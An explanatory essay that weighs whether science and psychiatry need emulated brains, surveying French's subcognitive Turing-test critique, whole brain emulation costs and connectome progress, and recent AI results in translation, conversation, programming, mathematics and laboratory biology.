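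| Flugly as a name for | Pages on the subject | Of these, pages with a "Flu" word nearby | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glamorous actress | 12,216 | 1 | 1 |
| An accountant in a film | 21,682 | 4 | 2 |
| A teddy bear | 508,833 | 421 | 10 |

The program put the three names in the same order as French had, but the evidence is thin. The actress's score depends on a single web page, and the program gave the accountant only 2, though French had thought the name worked perfectly for him. Turney also turned the questions into searches himself, assuming that a machine capable of ordinary conscious reasoning could do the same. Many of the 421 pages were presumably about bears called Fluffy, which isn't necessarily a flaw, since French thought that people make the same connection.

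French and a colleague, Christophe Labiouse, then asked the program about lawyers in *Why Co-occurrence Information Alone Is Not Sufficient to Answer Subcognitive Questions*, also from 2001. They report that people thought lawyers were most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks, and least like telephones, kangaroos and birds. The program rated lawyers most like computers, cats and telephones, and put slimeballs and bastards among the worst matches. It gave "lawyers as children" an even higher rating. Lawyers and children often appear in the same texts, such as reports of custody cases, but that doesn't make them alike.

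That exchange showed that simple word counts are a poor substitute for human associations, but not that a better method of learning from text would also fail. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) has since cast doubt on French's broader prediction by reporting that language models, which have never had a body or a childhood, passed a version of the test. The judges in that study asked about such things as the weather, daily activities, general knowledge and invented scenarios. French's judge would be harder to fool, because that judge would have survey results and dozens of rating questions. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that a judge can identify a machine without human experience through conversation.

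Even if French were right about the Turing test, his argument wouldn't show that science needs an emulated brain. He compared the test to a test of flight devised by two philosophers on an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. They watch a seagull and a machine on radar, and certify the machine as able to fly only if they can't tell the two apart. Helicopters, jet aircraft and hummingbirds all fail. French concluded that the Turing test detects human intelligence in particular, and that a very intelligent machine could fail it. Similarly, a machine can discover drugs without resembling a chemist. In a later article, *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), French recommended computers that interact with people instead of imitating them.

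French's argument also implies that a machine needs the experiences of a human life, which is not the same as needing an emulated brain. A brain scanned from an adult would come with that adult's memories and associations, so it might well pass. But French accepted that, in theory, people could build a machine that falls off bicycles and tastes strawberries. Such a machine could acquire the associations without copying anyone's brain.

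### The debate about replacing psychiatrists

Psychiatry seems to support French's argument better than chemistry does, because much of the work is understanding what another person means. Brown and colleagues, a group of psychiatrists and one neuroscientist, came close to his concerns when they debated the future of the profession in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. They did not discuss brain emulation, but both sides had definite views on what a machine would need.

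The psychiatrists Christian Brown and Giles Story expected AI to replace their profession. They thought computers would soon outdo people at the technical side of psychiatry, such as diagnosis and treatment planning, partly because smartphones can record a patient's behaviour over long periods. Early studies had already used such data to forecast relapses in bipolar disorder.

Brown and Story devoted more of their argument to relationships with patients. People readily see emotions and intentions in very simple moving objects, take comfort from them, and can be more honest with a computer than with a person. They argued that a future AI with enough data would model a patient's responses in such detail that it would understand the patient better than the psychiatrist did. They thought nothing about human behaviour was too mysterious to ever "simulate" artificially. This claim is about reproducing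 behaviour, so it does not require a copied brain.

Janaina Mourão-Miranda, a computational neuroscientist, and Justin Baker, a psychiatrist, argued the other side. They pointed out that psychiatric training data for AI were scarce and often relied on doubtful classifications of mental illness. Programs that diagnose from brain scans tended to do worse as the number of people in a study grew, which suggested that they couldn't handle the variation among patients. AI systems also did badly on anything very different from their training data. If a patient behaved in a way those data didn't cover, the system couldn't respond properly, whereas a human psychiatrist could fall back on common sense and knowledge of the patient's life.

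The objection about common sense is the closest argument in the debate to a claim that psychiatry is AI-complete. It implies that a narrow system would be inadequate, because any part of a person's general knowledge may suddenly become relevant. But Mourão-Miranda and Baker concluded that the machine would need more and better data and standard ways of judging the results, not that it would have to work like a brain. The data would have to come from hundreds or possibly thousands of patients and psychiatrists, over dozens of meetings each. Mourão-Miranda and Baker said that such collections were possible and that researchers were starting to make them.

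Their lasting objection was that psychiatry "will always be about connecting with another human", and that people in distress will always be best served by other people. Virtual reality excited them because it might let a patient feel that a distant psychiatrist was in the room. If they are right, the objection applies to an emulated psychiatrist as much as to any other program. Brown and Story noted that an AI's lack of a human body might limit how far people trust it, and software running a copied brain would have no human body either. Patients who want a psychiatrist with a human body may not be persuaded by the argument that the copy is still a person.

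The debate also barely covers superintelligence. Brown and Story mention it once, in a passage about the dangers of AI, where they say that people should regard it with caution because intelligence gave humans their power over nature. They don't claim that a machine as good as a psychiatrist would soon become superintelligent.

### Having the patient's kind of mind, or running it

A defender of the emulation argument could still reply that a psychiatrist understands a patient by having a similar mind, and that a machine would need one too. Some patients with schizophrenia invent words, and French's associations would help the psychiatrist judge whether a new word is a symptom or a joke. They would also help the psychiatrist tell whether "I'm tired of it all" is a complaint about work or a warning of suicide.

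Human psychiatrists, however, don't share all their patients' experiences. Most of those who treat people with hallucinations have presumably never had a hallucination of that kind. They learn about hallucinations from patients' descriptions, textbooks, supervision and earlier cases, and a machine could learn from much of the same material. A good deal of psychiatric understanding therefore comes from sources other than shared experience. But a psychiatrist who has never heard voices still knows from experience what fear, shame and sleeplessness are like. Researchers could investigate how much this shared experience matters by comparing how well people and machines predict what patients will do and help them to recover.

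Another proposal is to understand the patient by emulating his or her brain. Ari Schulman argues in his New Atlantis article that even a completely accurate model of a brain wouldn't necessarily give anyone an understanding of the mind. Newton wouldn't necessarily have found his laws by perfectly simulating a falling apple, because he would still have had to work out what governed the fall. Similarly, an emulation of a patient who stops eating would also stop wanting to eat, and the psychiatrist would still have to explain why.

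The copy's one real use would be to let a psychiatrist test a drug on it first, provided that the emulation included the chemistry on which the drug acts. But Krzanowski and Krzanowski point out that an emulation of a disordered brain would inevitably be disordered too. If it were also conscious, as supporters of emulation generally hope, the psychiatrist would be experimenting on a being that could suffer.

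Gubrud thought engineers could produce effective simulations of human behaviour without simulating brains. Brown and Story's AI clinician, which learns how one patient tends to respond, would be a simulation of this sort. It needs only a model good enough to produce the right response and detect when something has changed, not the patient's mind or one like it. Clinical trials are needed to determine whether patients get better with such systems.

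Some therapists would reject that standard as incomplete. The psychoanalyst Essig, in *Response to Levy and Gioia*, wants patients to value being recognised "by another embodied, mortal being". If this recognition is part of the treatment, and not just a way of delivering it, no machine can provide it by producing the right words. But this isn't an argument for emulation, because software that can be copied and restarted isn't mortal in the sense that a therapist is, and a copied brain without a body isn't embodied. The reasons for thinking that psychiatry needs a human being therefore tend to rule out an emulated brain too. Reasons that would allow an emulation also leave room for other machines.

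### Emulated mental disorder

An emulated psychiatrist might also need a psychiatrist. Krzanowski and Krzanowski, a philosopher and a consulting psychiatrist, argue this in three steps:

1. The brain carries out everything that the mind does.
2. Human brains are prone to mental disorders.
3. A faithful emulation does everything that the original brain does.

They conclude that the emulation is prone to mental disorders too. They are discussing copies of healthy brains, and claim only that such a copy could fall ill, as its original could. About 21% of American adults experienced mental illness in 2020.

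The argument applies to emulations that reproduce a complete working mind. Krzanowski and Krzanowski take their classification of emulations from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who published a technical plan for whole brain emulation in 2008. At the level called person emulation, the software can do all the tasks of some normal human job. At higher levels it is also conscious in the way a human is, and at the highest it counts as a continuation of the original person. An emulated scientist or psychiatrist would have to reach at least the level of person emulation.

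The conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of a faithful copy, so the argument depends mainly on the third premise. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that an emulation has to reproduce the brain's functions but not all the functions of the rest of the body. Some mental disorders have causes outside the brain, such as an overactive thyroid gland, and an emulation without a thyroid wouldn't develop those in the usual way, though it might develop others. Krzanowski and Krzanowski mention that flaws introduced during construction could also cause disorders, and an emulated person would have to get used to living as software. They accept that their argument is sound only if whole brain emulation is possible and Sandberg and Bostrom's assumptions hold.

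The more faithfully a machine reproduces a psychiatrist's brain, the more likely it is to reproduce that brain's susceptibility to depression along with its clinical judgement. A hospital would want only the judgement, but to remove the susceptibility, engineers would have to change how the copied brain works. If the altered version still did the job, exact emulation would not have been necessary.

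## How far brain emulation has come and what it would cost

If science and psychiatry had to wait for brain emulation, how long they waited would depend on microscopes, computers and what neuroscientists know about single cells. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a technical plan based on a workshop in Oxford. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed researchers' progress 17 years later and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation.

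### From a brain to a running program

Both works describe roughly the same procedure:

1. Scan the brain. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and image every slice with an electron microscope.
2. Reconstruct the wiring. Software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the points where one neuron passes signals to another. People then correct the software's mistakes, a job known as proofreading. The finished map is a connectome.
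3. Model the parts. Researchers choose equations for how neurons and synapses respond to signals, and set the numbers in them, such as the strength of each synapse.
4. Run the model. A computer works out the state of every part, moves forward by a fraction of a millisecond and does the same again. A simulated body supplies sensations and carries out movements.
5. Validate the result. Researchers compare the model with the original brain's activity, with the animal's behaviour, and with what happens when someone switches particular neurons on or off.

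Images of dead tissue show which neurons connect but not how they behave, so researchers also need recordings from living brains. Microscopes can record activity across most of a small brain at once, but too slowly to detect every signal. Electrodes can detect individual signals, but only from a small number of neurons.

To test an emulation's memory, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal, scanning its brain, and checking whether the emulation responds as trained. ZAPBench, a current benchmark, gives a model ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and scores its prediction of the next 30 seconds. Neither test requires a perfect match, and Sandberg and Bostrom would accept errors smaller than the brain's own random noise.

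### How much detail to copy

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from programs that handle concepts (level 1) to quantum interactions between molecules (level 11). The table gives their estimates for running a human brain at six of these levels. The last column gives the years in which they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power, based first on an optimistic reading of past computing trends and then on a cautious one.

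| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and each synapse's state | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Also electrical currents and ion channels within cells | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Also neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
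| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2048 or 2093 |
| 10 | Every single molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

Most of the experts at the workshop expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Two hoped to manage with less detail, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century.

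Brain emulation assumes that a model can ignore everything below some level of detail. Software that emulates an old computer copies the ones and zeros in the computer's memory and ignores the currents in its wires. Turbulent water has no such level, because small eddies keep affecting large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulating the brain would be infeasible if it has no such level either. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still called the necessary level of detail a central, unresolved question.

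### An estimate worked by hand

In 1998, Bostrom estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, which makes 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. If each synapse passes on 100 signals a second, the brain handles 5 × 10¹⁶ signals a second. He counted each signal as 5 bits, so at one operation per bit, the total is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second before rounding.

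The firing rate is the easiest factor to dispute. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recordings from human patients often average only 0.5 to 4 signals a second when little is happening. At one signal a second, the same calculation gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵, a hundred times less.

However, many simulations update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a signal arrives. With 10¹⁵ synapses and 1,000 steps a second, that makes 10¹⁸ updates, which is the level 4 figure in the table. (Sandberg and Bostrom also assume ten operations per update, which would make it 10¹⁹, but they claim only rough accuracy.)

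Modeling biochemistry takes far more computation. At level 6, the model divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁶ small compartments and tracks 100 substances in each, or 10¹⁸ quantities in all. It updates each quantity 10,000 times a second, and each update takes about 1,000 operations. The total is 10²⁵ operations a second, ten million times the level 4 figure.

Anthony asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus how much computing power would turn out to be needed to match human mental capability by any method (*What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability*). The median of 122 forecasters was 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, close to Bostrom's figure. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from 6.8 × 10¹⁴ to 4.3 × 10¹⁹, so the forecasters were very uncertain.

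Existing computers reach the lower estimates. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the supercomputer El Capitan, which performs more than 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and the first version of xAI's Colossus cluster, which could in theory exceed 10²⁰ at lower precision. Level 6 would take about 100,000 clusters of that size. Supercomputers like El Capitan typically cost around $600 million, so the optimistic forecast that level 4 would be possible for $1 million by 2019 was badly wrong.

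Memory has replaced processing power as the main hardware problem. A single modern chip can do the arithmetic fast enough to simulate a mouse brain with simplified neurons, but the model needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and the chip has only 0.288 terabytes. Between 2004 and 2024, the processing power of leading supercomputers grew about 42,400-fold, while their memory grew only 540-fold.

One team has used 14,000 graphics chips to run a model with roughly as many neurons as a human brain, but had no human wiring map to base it on. The simplified models behind Zanichelli and colleagues' hardware estimates leave out long-term changes in synapses, so an emulation of a scientist built that way could not form new memories, such as the results of yesterday's experiment.

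### What researchers have mapped and run

No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while telling individual neurons apart. The next table shows how much has been mapped and recorded in five species. It is based on Zanichelli and colleagues, except for the fly's wiring.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | Complete, for several worms | About half the neurons |
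| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete, for both sexes | Most of the brain, but not neuron by neuron |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1% of the neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Hundreds of neurons |

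A map of an animal's wiring may not be enough to simulate all its behaviour. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986. BAAIWorm, a simulation from 2024, models 136 of its neurons in detail and links them to a simulated body, which crawls in a realistic zigzag towards attractive chemicals. The simulation doesn't yet reproduce the worm's other behaviour, such as learning which smells go with food.

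Another team activated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring, because neurons also release substances that act on cells they have no synapse with. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides, an important group of these substances.

Work on the fruit fly has produced the most impressive results. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of a female fly's brain, with about 50 million synapses, after 33 person-years of proofreading. Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 review, and his colleagues used the map to simulate more than 127,000 neurons. The simulated neurons all have the same properties. Each adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses in the map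 multiplied by a single number for the whole brain, which the team tuned using what biologists knew about how flies respond to sugar.

When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, as it does in a real fly. The team compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91% were correct. Only one number in the model was fitted, so this accuracy is strong evidence that a fly's wiring determines much of what its brain does.

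However, the tests mainly covered feeding and antenna cleaning, and biologists already understood both circuits well. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* makes a similar point about most published models of this kind. The result may also not carry over to people. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that flies' brains are much alike and their wiring drives what they do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning.

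The company Eon Systems later connected Shiu's brain model to a simulated fly body and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload* gives the company's description of several behaviours "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". Two weeks after the announcement, other researchers reported that a neural network based on a worm's connectome could also control a simulated fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes this as a warning about the use of deep learning in such models. If a network based on a worm's connectome can make a simulated fly walk, then walking is weak evidence that a model works like a fly's brain.

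In September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus and Google published a complete map, or connectome, of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and hobbyists soon had it playing Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned one track and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produced most of the behavior.

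More careful work followed in November. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, describes a Janelia model that connects a map of the fly's nerve cord to each of the 96 muscles in its legs and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When the researchers prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity like that of living flies making similar movements. Activating those neurons while it walked forward made it turn. This test is harder to pass by accident than looking like a walking fly on video, because it compares neural activity in the model with neural activity in the animal. However, the test covers only walking, and machine learning helps fill in what the map leaves out.

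A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong or fast each synapse is, or how easily each neuron fires. Electron microscopes also reveal little about which chemicals a synapse uses and which receptors receive them. Some of the missing information may be recoverable from the images, since one study of mouse cortex found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Psychiatry would be a hard case, because many psychiatric drugs act on the missing chemistry.

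The MICrONS project recorded neurons in a living mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the same cubic millimetre of tissue, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025 the project had proofread over 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells.

Another group trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mouse visual cortex, without using data on how the neurons were wired. The network learned to predict how real neurons would respond to films that were not in its training data. Because it reproduces the cortex's responses without copying its wiring, it is a simulation rather than an emulation, which suggests that even brain tissue may be easier to simulate than to emulate.

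### The price of a whole brain

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of the cost of mapping a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

A human brain has 2,000 to 2,800 times the volume of a mouse's. At the same price per cubic millimetre as a mouse brain, imaging a human brain would cost between $400 billion and $840 billion, and finishing in five years would take at least 40,000 microscopes. The raw images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. Recent zebrafish projects spent roughly $100 per neuron from start to finish. At that rate, 86 billion human neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and the cost could be higher because human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

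These estimates assume that methods don't improve, but they already have. The first worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the newest tracing software makes so few mistakes that proofreading a cubic millimetre of mouse brain now costs about as much as imaging it. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the Wellcome estimate would fall to between $400 million and $600 million. The saving comes from AI that doesn't emulate a brain, so ordinary AI progress may bring emulation closer.

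A map is only the second of the five steps, and the timetable has slipped before. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately, but 17 years later no simulation of any animal did well on all ten measures used by Zanichelli and colleagues. An online overview of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful models of brains with under a million neurons might be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. For the human brain, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a timeline of "likely a few decades".

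### Forecasts that looked to the brain

In 2017 the magazine IEEE Spectrum asked a range of technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain. The economist Robin Hanson, who had attended the Oxford workshop and written a book about a society of emulated people, expected it within about a century if people managed to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if they didn't. He thought computers could reach that level without emulation, but that it would take at least a century longer.

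Others in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) gave widely different forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029, and Bostrom thought a small number of decades was credible. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected machines recognisably as intelligent and conscious as people to take well over 100 years.

Two years earlier, the neuroscientist Steve Potter had been as cautious as Brooks. In an interview with AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies the future of AI, he said it would take over a hundred years to develop a robot butler that could convince you it was human. He thought the brain was much more complex than Kurzweil believed, so duplicating human intelligence would take far longer than Kurzweil predicted. He also guessed that only about 20 of the 30,000 people who attend the main neuroscience conference wanted to build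 human-level AI. But he expected AI researchers to borrow ideas from neuroscience piece by piece, rather than wait until someone understood the whole brain.

Since then, AI has advanced mainly by the route Hanson thought would be slower, through systems that *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes as fundamentally different from models of the brain. By 2025 language models had passed a version of the Turing test, so the conversational part of Potter's butler took about ten years instead of a hundred. Nobody has built a robot body that passes for human. The centuries Hanson predicted haven't passed, but his order of events already looks wrong, since AI can hold a human conversation while emulation researchers are still working out how a fly turns.

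In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom named AI as a technology that might overtake emulation. The missing data and the cost of scanning suggest that a human emulation is decades away. That would delay human-level AI only if such AI required emulation, and the arguments that it does are weak.

Forecasters seem to agree. In 2025 or earlier, the forecast on a related Metaculus question, listed beside Anthony's, was a 2% chance that emulation would be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence. If emulation were the only route, it would also have to be the first, so anyone who accepts that forecast and expects human-level AI to arrive can give at most a 2% chance that it requires emulation.

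## What AI has done on tasks once called AI-complete, from translation to science

While emulation researchers were working on worms and flies, engineers built other kinds of AI that can do many tasks once called AI-complete. In 2012 Yampolskiy named machine translation, image understanding, commonsense planning and judging a Turing test as strong candidates for the label. He also wrote that no program could yet turn a plain-language description into working software, except in very restricted fields.

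### Translation, images and programming

In 1960, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained why translation might need general knowledge. In his example, a boy is looking for his toy box and finds that "the box was in the pen". Many languages have different words for a playpen and a writing pen, so a translator must know that a toy box fits in only one of them. Bar-Hillel thought no computer could have all the general knowledge that translation requires.

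In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that a program built only for translation had matched professional translators on Chinese news when judges assessed one sentence at a time. That same year, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk found that judges who read whole documents still preferred the professionals. General language models have since overtaken specialised programs. In the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation's contest, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first or joint first in nine of eleven language pairs. The organisers still called translation "not solved yet" in the title of their report.

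Image understanding also began with a narrow success. In 2015, a neural network that could only sort photographs into 1,000 categories left the right category out of its five best guesses 3.6% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a person who took a similar test. A broader test called MMMU has university-level questions about charts, medical scans, sheet music and other images. In August 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 84.2% for its model GPT-5, while students of the subjects had scored between 76% and 89%.

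The programming benchmark SWE-bench gives a model real problem reports from open-source projects, then runs tests on the code it writes. The best model solved about 2% of the problems in 2023. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a subset that people had screened for faulty problems. Yampolskiy's definition of programming requires more than passing these tests, because the code must also meet requirements that nobody wrote down. For example, students asked to write a program that plays tic-tac-toe know that it shouldn't take more than a minute over each move.

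### Open conversation

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran the controlled Turing test described in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The 284 participants, students and paid online volunteers, played 1,023 games. Jones and Bergen registered their plan in advance and told some of the models to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

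| System | Given the persona | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

A machine that judges couldn't tell from a person would score about 50%. GPT-4.5 scored higher, so judges took it for the human more often than they chose the actual human. Its score halved without the persona, although its knowledge was unchanged. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's remarks into questions, did about as well as GPT-4o. The scores therefore depend heavily on style, which people supplied by writing the persona.

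A five-minute chat is much easier than the unlimited test in the formal proofs of AI-completeness, in which a judge could ask the machine to fix software. GPT-4.5 passed the short test, but OpenAI reported that it solved only 38% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software fixes. The Turing test result also casts doubt on Yampolskiy's suggestion that judging a Turing test is AI-complete. If it is, then the people who judged GPT-4.5 with its persona failed at an AI-complete task, since they identified the human only 27% of the time.

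None of these systems emulates a brain, and their developers don't scan brains or measure neurons to build them. A language model is a neural network containing billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text as short pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. After "I carried the soup home in a", it should give "flask" a higher probability than "sieve". In most current models, each layer combines information from the earlier tokens, so "soup" can affect the prediction several words later. During training, backpropagation adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that came next more probable, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Companies then train the model on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, and on problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and programming. Models that accept images convert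 them into similar pieces.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by not much more than the square root of x. Mathematicians had long believed it, but nobody had proved it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

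Few people expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Tao had also explained that mathematicians valued the problem highly as a test of originality, because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

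*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge describes who did what. By his account, he and Claude were trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a similar problem about polynomials. Stepanov's method relies on functions that equal zero several times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude suggested imitating this with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum of length X, the chain would have √X links, so a sum of length one million would need a thousand. Alpöge said that Claude had dozens of such ideas.

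The timeline in his note starts on 6 October, with a result announced by OpenAI, and ends on 16 November. In an earlier attempt described by Anthropic, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new related result. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check its work, and Alpöge and a colleague checked it.

The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A mathematician who uses Lean writes each step of an argument as code, and the computer accepts it only if it follows from earlier steps. This means that nobody has to check every step by hand, which Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics. A day after the release, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*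 (2026) lists four checks:

1. Experts had already confirmed that the library states the Riemann hypothesis correctly.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

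The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran further checks on his university's computers. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November another group at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed as well.

People will need longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to it with three AI systems, but the guide still assumes thirteen steps because nobody has yet written up all of the Lean argument in ordinary mathematical language.

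### OpenAI's manuscripts and calculations in physics

Alpöge worked closely with Claude, but OpenAI mostly left its model to work alone. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. The papers fall into 372 groups of results, or about one for every eleven problems, and some make only partial progress on a problem. People posed the problems, chose which ones to give the model, and edited one of the papers to make it easier to read.

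OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. A sign error had ruined an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction from it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had come with Lean code. About 45% of the papers did, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, warns that readers need to test AI-written code before trusting it, and that in many cases nobody had done so systematically. According to a passage from the post, quoted on the social network Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For instance, one paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960 in full, but its code proves only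 a weaker result.

In September an Anthropic model put a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, completing the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalise. As Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains, the model followed a 1995 account of the argument. People had therefore supplied the mathematical ideas, and the model filled in every detail, which is a different achievement from finding a new proof.

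*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a leading expert up to a day. The model got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers chose problems with definite answers and worked out solutions in advance. They first marked several of the model's answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in their own solutions.

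AI has also found formulas that people had not given it to check. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a formula in particle physics, and another OpenAI model proved it. According to the paper's description, quoted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), the solution also passed a check by hand and several consistency tests.

### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

Testing a hypothesis in biology takes lab work, such as growing cells, rather than just running a program, and most hypotheses fail. Researchers have nevertheless begun to test ideas proposed by AI.

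In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan and colleagues (2025) asked Google's AI co-scientist for drugs that might treat liver scarring. The co-scientist is a group of language models that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. It suggested drugs aimed at three kinds of proteins that control gene activity. The team tested them on small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. Drugs aimed at two of the three kinds reduced scarring without poisoning the cells.

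Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtual Lab of AI Agents Designs New SARS-CoV-2 Nanobodies*, had language models work as a research team, with one as lead scientist. The models chose the software tools and designed 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to attach to newer variants of the COVID-19 virus. When people made and tested the nanobodies, two stood out because they attached better to a newer variant and still attached to the original virus.

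In a third study, *Robin* (Ghareeb and colleagues, 2025), the AI also interpreted the results. The researchers asked Robin, a system of several AI agents, to suggest treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping retinal cells clear away debris and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs, then Robin analysed the data and chose the next experiment. The best candidate was ripasudil, an existing eye drug. The experiments used cells in dishes, so they don't show that ripasudil would help patients.

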